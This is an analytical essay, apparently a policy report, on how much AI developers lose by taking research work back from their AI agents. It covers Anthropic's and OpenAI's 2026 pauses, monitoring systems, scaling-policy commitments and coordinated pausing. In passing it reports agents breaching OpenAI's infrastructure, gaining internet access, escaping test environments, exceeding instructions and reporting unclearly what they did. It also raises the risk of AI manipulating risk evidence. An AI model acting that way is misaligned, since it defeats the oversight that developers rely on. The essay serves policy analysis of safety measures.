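Unlike software that sets prices or fires interceptors, an AI developer's models increasingly design their own successors. They write the code, run the experiments and monitor the training that produce the next model. A developer that takes this work back gets its next model later. That model would have sped up the research after it, so the delay can also push back the models that follow.

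### How a delay compounds

Suppose two developers have just finished equally good models, and each needs eight months to build the next one. Each new model speeds up research enough that its successor takes a quarter less time to build than it did. The table shows the month in which each model is ready, depending on what the developer withdraws.

| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
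| Uses every new model in research at once | 8 | 14 | 18.5 | 21.9 |
| Stops all research for two months at the start | 10 | 16 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Waits a month before using each new model in research | 8 | 14.25 | 19 | 22.6 |
| Never uses the new models in research | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

The two-month stop delays every later model by the same two months. The developer still falls further behind in what its models can do, because two months is a quarter of the time it takes to build the first model and more than half of the time it takes to build the fourth. If it keeps new models out of research permanently, the delay grows, reaching ten months by the fourth model.

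A waiting period delays a developer by less than its full length, at least at first. During a one-month wait, the developer keeps using its older model and completes an eighth of the work on the next model, instead of the sixth it would have completed with the new one. It therefore finishes about a week late, and falls another week behind with each model after that. By the sixth model, the total delay is more than a month.

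Research also needs computing power, and a better model doesn't give the developer more chips. If chips are the bottleneck, each new model speeds up research by less than the example assumes, so keeping it out of research for a while delays the developer less. An estimate of the penalty therefore has to start with how much of the research AI does and how much it speeds up the rest.

### What developers have delegated

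Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

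In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

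Claude also does some research with little supervision. In one project, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

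Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models for a next step without showing them what happened afterwards. In 64 per cent of these cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But in 127 other cases, when the researcher had done well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

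OpenAI measures delegation by working time. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August the agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Most of their output was code, technical help and experiment monitoring, with very little high-level planning.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a November follow-up that gave success rates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when writing code to run finished models. OpenAI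 cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone.

A developer that takes back only some of these tasks can therefore choose ones where it loses little. A job its agents fail at three times in four is one example, whereas if it reclaims the monitoring of training runs, somebody has to watch them overnight.

### How much speed a developer would lose

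When engineers produce eight times as much code, model development speeds up by less than a factor of eight. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half on reviewing results and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes about 5.6 weeks, so it is less than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic says human review of code has already become such a bottleneck for it.

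METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate the overall effect. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

If AI accounted for all of the acceleration, returning to the working methods of a year ago would halve Anthropic's speed, so each month of withdrawal would set it back about half a month. The loss would be smaller if more chips or staff explained part of the acceleration, and larger if the company gave up AI altogether, because its staff were already using Claude a year ago. This estimate is only a rough starting point, but it is much lower than one based on the figures for code.

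OpenAI has asked its researchers about the loss more directly. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep its most advanced coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and people may overrate a tool they are used to. If the answers are accurate, a developer that withdrew its agents while its rivals kept theirs would be competing as if it had lost 40 per cent of its staff.

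### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI began to take authority back from its models on 20 July 2026, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that training runs used to execute code, then restored it with many more restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of smaller jobs were still on hold when the statement appeared.

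OpenAI says that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has given a figure for only one part of this, a new system that monitors models' use of tools in training and testing. The system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When it raises its most urgent alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

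Monitoring continues after the pauses end. If a developer has 120 units of computing power for its agents and must use 20 to monitor them, it has 100 left for research and loses a sixth of the total. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 30 per cent to keep the agents, so on these figures a developer loses much less by monitoring them closely than by doing without them.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that one of its new models, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as critical under its safety rules. It then restricted Astra to more secure systems. *Research acceleration* reports that within a week, the computing power OpenAI's researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount they used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell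 by only about 2 per cent.

The shutdown in July had been far more disruptive, because it affected a service that many projects shared. OpenAI reports a sharp fall in reinforcement learning until teams had adapted their work to the restrictions. Researchers who can't use one model can switch to another, but they had no substitute for the shared service. Even the switch away from Astra may have reduced progress by more than 2 per cent, since experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less about the next strong one.

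A third interruption began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls now in place. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI follows this advice, part of the delay will recur with every run.

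### What happened to OpenAI's position

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not stop with it. In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with competing developers, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

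The interruptions did not keep OpenAI from releasing models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and demand was so high that it temporarily closed its $200 plan to new subscribers. But it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes its head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

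At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests that OpenAI stayed in the leading group after all three interruptions. But Amodei's description is rough, and a company could lose several weeks without contradicting it.

Even an exact comparison of the two companies' models in November could not show how far the pauses set OpenAI back. A model released in September has usually done much of its training before July, so some of the delay would appear only in later models. Nobody knows how far ahead OpenAI would have been without the pauses, and both companies were changing their staff, chips and methods in the meantime. Their agents were also improving. If OpenAI lost six weeks of training but gained much better coding agents over the same summer, it might look as if it had lost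 nothing.

OpenAI also paused because its systems had misbehaved. Like the Zillow and Cruise cases, its pause is therefore weak evidence of the penalty for withdrawing authority from models that behave well.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and its security against theft. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

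The company is still selling its existing models, but it has moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Moving them may cost more than delaying pretraining, because they can't do their old jobs in the meantime, whereas researchers can put idle chips to other uses.

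A third measure directly withdraws delegated authority. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The company describes this as an experiment. During the wait, its researchers can keep using older models, as in the example at the start of this section.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, though, and other news may have moved the price.

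### Three measures and three very different delays

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay later advances. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports results for two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

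The group begins with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei proposes that the law require of all frontier developers. It assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Research would then always depend on AI that is at least two or three months out of date. Each improvement would come a little later, which would also delay the next one. The median delay is about 2 months by the first milestone and between 3.5 and 5 months by the second.

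A 14-day waiting period has a similar but smaller effect. If a developer kept to it for as long as AI was accelerating its own development, the median delay would be about 2 weeks at the first milestone and 4 weeks at the second. In both cases, the delay is about as long as the waiting period at the first milestone and nearly twice as long at the second.

The six-week pretraining delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about an hour and a half for each day of delay. The delay happens once and affects one stage of the work. Researchers keep using their best existing models to design experiments and improve methods, and much of what they learn during the delay goes into the next model when its training begins. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. OpenAI's experience in August gives the estimate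 some support, since its researchers quickly found other uses for most of the computing power they could no longer use for Astra.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both views can be right if one is about product releases and the other is about research progress. The next Claude model may reach customers six weeks late, and a rival with a newer product could win business in that time. Anthropic's research could still be only a few days behind where it would have been. The six-week figure is more relevant to a company worried about next quarter's sales, and the figure of a few days is more relevant to one worried about who automates AI research first.

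All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they describe a process that nobody has observed. They may also overstate the effect of a waiting period, because Amodei's proposal applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could use minor updates in its research immediately, and it might hardly have to wait if it split one large improvement into ten small ones.

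### What remains of a lead

Suppose a 60-to-90-day waiting period delays the developer that adopts it by two months, while its nearest rival carries on as before. A three-month lead would shrink to one month by the first milestone, and a developer that started only one month ahead would reach that milestone a month after its rival. The next table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

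| Measure | Delay, in months | A three-month lead becomes | A one-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 0.1 | 2.9 ahead | 0.9 ahead |
| 14-day wait, first milestone | 0.5 | 2.5 ahead | 0.5 ahead |
| 14-day wait, second milestone | 1 | 2 ahead | Level |
| 60-to-90-day wait, first milestone | 2 | 1 ahead | 1 behind |
| 60-to-90-day wait, second milestone | 3.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 2 behind | 2.5 to 4 behind |

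A developer with a three-month lead would still be ahead at the first milestone despite the longer wait, but not at the second. A developer that intends to wait alone therefore needs to decide in advance when it will stop. Otherwise it may keep the same policy into the second year, when its lead no longer covers the delay. Amodei also puts American developers at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a company that could accept falling behind its American rivals would use up a good part of its lead over Chinese developers.

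The table assumes that the whole delay falls on the company that waits. But a rival that learns from the leader would slow down too. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. If the stronger model comes out two months later, the model trained on it may also be delayed, and the leader then loses less than two months of its lead. The leader could also lose more than two months, if customers and researchers who want the newest model leave for the rival and help it speed up.

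### Whether stopping alone only changes who is in front

*When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone. One company could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that a joint pause could allow. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause when its models reached certain capabilities.

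The argument that a developer loses its lead if it stops while rivals continue is strongest against a long, complete pause. On the AI Futures Project's figures, a developer with a lead of a month or more could adopt the 14-day wait and still be first to fully automate AI research. The argument is therefore no objection to small withdrawals of authority, and Anthropic now seems to accept this in practice.

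In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals follow a company's example, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such refusals, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. If that is right, a company that withdraws authority from AI may lose some time but gain researchers, and its rivals may follow to compete for staff. The evidence is one executive's experience of hiring, and most of the practices that rivals have copied were probably less of a sacrifice than slowing their research. Amodei still regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

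Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, before negotiations on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, a pause may be worthwhile even if it changes nothing technically, because it shows a rival the country's intentions. But the proposal is for a country, and a single company that paused would show only its own intentions, while its domestic competitors could carry on.

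RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post about the delay, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The commenter imagines a developer that thinks powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the developer builds it, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

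That conclusion depends on rivals ignoring the pause. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95 per cent if they joined it. Stopping first is then better if the developer thinks the others are more than 57 per cent likely to follow, since 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80. Few developers could be so confident today, but the threshold falls quickly if the developer is less sure of its own superiority. If it thinks its own chance of success is 65 per cent, it needs to be only about 14 per cent sure that the others will follow.

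Every developer has a reason to overrate its own safety. Another commenter, Afterimage, suspects that Amodei would put the risk of disaster very low, possibly below 1 per cent, if Anthropic got there first. Rivals may believe the same of themselves, and they can't all be the safest. A developer that uses this argument to keep delegating ought to ask whether an outsider would give it the same 20-point advantage.

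Rivals also have to believe the withdrawal is real. A third commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young replies that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. If Archimedes is right, the delay hardly set Anthropic back, and a competitor that suspects this has no reason to slow down in return.

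## Withdrawing alone at a lower cost

An actor that cannot persuade its rivals to withdraw can still choose how much authority it takes back, when, and for how long. It would normally start with the measures that disadvantage it least, and turn to those that depend on other people's reactions only if the first ones are not enough.

### Taking back only the riskiest decisions

In the retail example at k = 2, a retailer that withdraws its agents entirely while its rival keeps delegating saves 4 a month in expected harm and loses 5 in earnings. Suppose that price cuts of more than a tenth cause three-quarters of the harm but bring in only a fifth of the earnings. If the retailer requires approval only for those cuts, it saves 3 and loses 1. This leaves it 2 better off instead of 1 worse off, whatever the rival does.

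This fails if the retailer sets the wrong limit. An agent that may cut a price by a tenth without asking can do so twice, lowering it by 19 per cent. A rule can also fail if it relies on a mistaken judgement by the software it restrains. Allowing Patriot to fire automatically only at missiles would not have saved the British Tornado, because the battery had classified the aircraft as a missile.

OpenAI limited its losses in a similar way when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Huxiu's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), the model had fallen short both in staying within its authorised limits and in telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra on the main agent tasks at a fifth of the price. This gave customers something new to buy while OpenAI withheld the riskier model. But a substitute that does nearly the same work may carry some of the same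 risks.

The restriction also has to match the danger. A developer that fears a model will go wrong inside the company gains little by delaying its release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two restrictions that Anthropic chose. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Such a pause reduces sales and guards against customers who would misuse a model. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, which slows research but guards against the danger inside the company.

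### Setting an end date

Fixing an end date in advance limits the total loss, which matters most when the monthly loss compounds. If the monthly loss starts at 1 and grows by a fifth each month, the total loss is about 3.6 for a three-month withdrawal and about 40 for a twelve-month one.

But the danger may remain when the date arrives. Anthropic has found that laboratory trials of whether its models help people make biological weapons take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. A 14-day waiting period is too short for a test that takes three months. The actor could instead make its return depend on a test result, but then it wouldn't know in advance how much it would lose by withdrawing.

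Anthropic has mixed the two approaches. It has set an end date for its pretraining delay but may extend it, and the 14-day wait may also grow longer, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Lifland values the short wait partly as practice for longer ones. The second Patriot accident in Iraq happened under a procedure that commanders had improvised within days, which suggests that practice has some value.

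### Leaving defensive uses alone

A retailer that takes pricing back from its AI agents can still let them look for stolen credit cards, and an army that stops software from choosing targets can still let it intercept rockets. Such exemptions lower the penalty for withdrawing, and some also prevent the withdrawal from creating new dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. People could hardly read all the logs themselves. The 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at improving future models, so this monitoring could apparently continue.

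Exemptions tend to spread, because staff who want to keep their agents have a reason to call their work defensive. They will often be partly right, because defensive work can have other uses. A model that finds security flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other people's, and research that makes agents more reliable also makes them more useful.

The guard may also be the same system that caused the worry. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, AI systems may have manipulated the evidence. A developer in that position might do better to use an older model that it understands well, if that model is still good enough to detect problems.

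### Spending a lead

An actor that is ahead can withdraw for a while and still be ahead afterwards, but it can use each month of its lead only once. Withdrawing early gives it experience while mistakes still do little damage, but leaves less of the lead for being careful when its systems are most dangerous. If it waits until then, the lead may be gone. A three-month lead that shrinks by a week every month is down to about five weeks after eight months.

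The actor also has to know how far ahead it is, but its rivals may conceal their progress. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can end a lead overnight. Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect the next model's weights, which also protects the lead time it might later want to use.

Gaining a lead can make the danger arrive sooner. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose a developer gains a three-month lead, and the competition this provokes brings dangerous AI forward by four months for everyone. Even if the developer later uses its whole lead for caution, the world has a month less to prepare than if it had never raced.

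### The promise that Anthropic dropped

An actor with no lead to give up can promise to withdraw if its rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, began in September 2023 with a stronger promise, which did not depend on what other companies did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

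It had some effect. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated these and related safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic calls the cost reasonable.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest standard of security against state hackers as "currently not possible".

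The policy adds Anthropic's usual argument against stopping alone, that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A careful developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument about rivals seems the strongest of these. Uncertain tests are a reason to write better thresholds, but they don't explain why a promise should depend on competitors. The promise to pause was meant for cases where a safeguard is impossible, and the 2023 policy called for a long pause in such cases. But Anthropic also says that the situation in which it pauses and careless rivals carry on "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before facing that situation.

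### What Appendix A requires Anthropic to know about its rivals

Appendix A of the new policy contains three narrower promises. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

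| Scenario | Evidence about rivals | Anthropic's promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction | One careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel it |
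| A rival adopts a better mitigation | Strong evidence that the mitigation is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic need not delay anything |

The first promise commits Anthropic to using up a lead under two conditions, one of which may already hold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold by itself. The other condition almost certainly does not hold, because Anthropic's American rivals are so close. Constantin notes that a day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement.

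Anthropic has found it hard to measure even its own speed-up. METR calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Evidence about a competitor would usually be much worse. Anthropic removed information from its public report that could help other developers speed up, and those developers have the same reason to withhold the evidence on which these promises depend.

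The second scenario requires such evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of providing it, the chance that all four will do so is only 24 per cent. Two developers with the same promise could also go on delegating indefinitely without breaking it, because neither would have to improve its safeguards until the other had shown that its own were strong.

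The third scenario is the easiest to trigger because it requires evidence about only one rival. But it doesn't require any delay, so a competitor that paused its own research could not use it to make Anthropic pause too.

Unlike the 2023 promise, none of the three obliges Anthropic to stop when a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, the policy relies on procedure. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because others would create the risk anyway, it must explain how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own. If that reasoning plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. These requirements make the excuse harder to use carelessly, but still allow it.

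Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July, contains no waiting period. It was still the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The 14-day wait and the pretraining delay are decisions separate from the policy, and Amodei hopes to formalise them over time. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when Appendix A doesn't require it to, but Anthropic remains equally free to resume.

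### How much the old promise was worth

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discusses complaints about Anthropic, including one from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the policy needed flexibility, and that over the past year Anthropic had made many choices that were good for safety and expensive for the company.

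Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed for it. Earlier versions included a statement that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky grants that readers could easily have thought the company had made firmer commitments than it had.

This is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but it means the original promise was less reliable than it seemed. A rival that had read the warning knew the commitment might disappear once it became burdensome. In the retail example at k = 2, a rival withdraws only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other retailer will. A promise that raises its confidence from 40 to 60 per cent therefore changes its decision, but one that raises it only to 45 per cent does not. After February 2026, rivals have reason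 to trust the next such promise less.

One defence of conditional promises is that unconditional ones let the least careful developer set the pace. This is sound if the company making the argument really is more careful than its rival and the rival really won't stop. But some developer will always be the least careful, so the argument could justify carrying on forever. An actor might do better to promise small steps unconditionally and attach conditions only to large ones. For example, Anthropic can tolerate a 14-day wait whatever its rivals do, so people have more reason to believe that it will actually wait.

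### Getting others to reward the step

If customers, recruits or regulators reward a withdrawal, the reward offsets part of its cost. At k = 2, the retailer that withdraws its agents completely and alone is worse off by 1 a month. It could afford this if shoppers who prefer human decisions brought in a little more than that.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim of a "race to the top" as making AI companies compete on safety. Amodei's second essay describes recruits who tell other companies why they turned them down, and customers and journalists who exert similar pressure. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and Anthropic's published risk analyses can improve public oversight.

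Rivals have copied measures that required little sacrifice. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first policy. But these frameworks are promises about future models, so they do not slow down current ones, and Anthropic has since weakened its framework.

Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons are the best example of a costly restraint that spread. Amodei lists the company's biological safeguards among choices that were "very costly to us commercially", and Anthropic says some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. It doesn't name those companies, and they may have acted because of their own tests or government pressure.

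Other cases are less encouraging. When OpenAI took on classified work for the Pentagon, it announced limits similar to those that had led Anthropic to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic's restraint spread, at least on paper, but OpenAI got the business. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, which Anthropic still supports.

The pauses of 2026 could be another example of imitation, since Anthropic delayed its pretraining only after OpenAI had interrupted its training. But Johnson reports that models from both companies, as well as Google and Meta, had escaped from test environments that summer. The two companies may have reacted to the same kind of scare, like the banks that restricted AI agents within weeks of one another.

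Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy because Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, which is a bad trade if the safety practices are inadequate. He also argues that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, so rivals may overestimate how much it helps with hiring.

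Mowshowitz adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the strategy is less powerful from there. If they are right, a company that gives up its lead to be more cautious loses less influence than the argument for staying in front implies.

An army has less to gain from publicity. If it announces that an officer must approve every interception, it tells the enemy that missiles might get through if they are fired faster than officers can approve interceptions.

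### A two-month lead and a three-month withdrawal

Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival. Its agents have begun to exceed their instructions, and it wants to take AI out of its research for three months to find out why. If its research runs at a share s of normal speed during that time, it loses 3 × (1 − s) months of progress, so it is still ahead if s is more than a third. The rough estimate for Anthropic, based on METR's findings, was that research without the past year's AI would run at about half speed. The table also assumes that research runs at three-quarters of normal speed if the developer withdraws AI from only the riskiest work.

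| What the developer does | Speed it keeps | Months lost | Position after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all research | None | 3 | 1 month behind |
| Takes AI out of all research | Half | 1.5 | Half a month ahead |
| Takes AI out of all research for one month, then out of only the riskiest work for two | Half, then three-quarters | 1 | 1 month ahead |
| Takes AI out of only the riskiest work | Three-quarters | 0.75 | 1.25 months ahead |

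The developer may overestimate its lead. If it is only one month ahead, taking AI out of all research for three months leaves it half a month behind its rival, while the one-month version leaves them level. It may also be slow to notice that the rival has caught up. At half speed it loses another half month of lead for every month it doesn't notice, so three months without AI would leave it no margin for error.

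The one-month version looks best. The developer keeps its agents watching for security threats, announces the withdrawal with an end date, and tells its rival what evidence would persuade it to continue. By the end of the first month, it has lost half a month of its lead. If the rival has withdrawn to the same degree by then, the developer can keep AI out of all its research for the other two months and finish a month and a half ahead. If not, it gives its agents back everything except the riskiest work and finishes one month ahead.

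If the company still doesn't know by then why the agents exceed their instructions, it can keep them out of the riskiest work for another four months before the rival catches up. After that, it must choose between falling behind and relying on agents it doesn't trust. If it believes the rival would be just as careful, lost sales are almost its only reason to give that work back to the agents.

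## Getting competing companies to withdraw together

A developer that no longer has a lead can still restrict its agents without falling behind if its rivals have to do the same. Companies under one government, or a few friendly ones, can arrange this more easily than hostile states can, because a legislature can bind them all and a court can fine any that disobey. The companies can also try to reach an agreement among themselves.

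### How four instruments change the payoffs

In the retail example, k is the monthly harm that a retailer's agents do to that retailer alone. A retailer does better by withdrawing when k is above 1 if its rival has withdrawn, or above 3 if its rival still delegates.

A voluntary agreement doesn't change k, so it helps only retailers that would withdraw if they trusted each other to do the same. Liability raises k without requiring anyone to reach an agreement, which makes it useful in a market with thousands of firms.

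A uniform legal limit effectively raises k by the expected fine. At k = 0.5, an expected fine of more than 2.5 a month makes withdrawing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine itself has to be more than 5.

Under licensing, a regulator decides case by case, so a retailer that can show its agents are safe keeps them, and society doesn't lose the benefit of good systems. But if the regulator stops only one of the two retailers, that one bears the whole competitive loss. Something similar happened to AI developers in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The restrictions came at different times, so neither company could count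 on its rival being held back too.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who can evade it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Companies that keep their word | Companies that don't sign, or that cheat quietly | A signatory speeds up and the others follow instead of objecting |
| Liability and insurance | The company at fault or its insurer, usually after the harm | Companies that can't pay, or whose fault nobody can prove | Careless companies pay the same premiums as careful ones |
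| Licensing or supervision | Applicants, through fees and delays, and taxpayers | Companies that mislead the regulator or win it over | The regulator refuses nobody, or only companies the government dislikes |
| Uniform legal limit | Every company it covers, and customers who wait longer for better products | Companies that relabel their work or stay just below the threshold | Exempt work grows quickly while progress hardly slows |

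### Pausing when one company finds a danger

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a scheme in which one company's discovery of a dangerous capability stops work at all of them. Suppose that a developer's new model turns out to be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
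2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
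5. The developers resume when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one the model failed.

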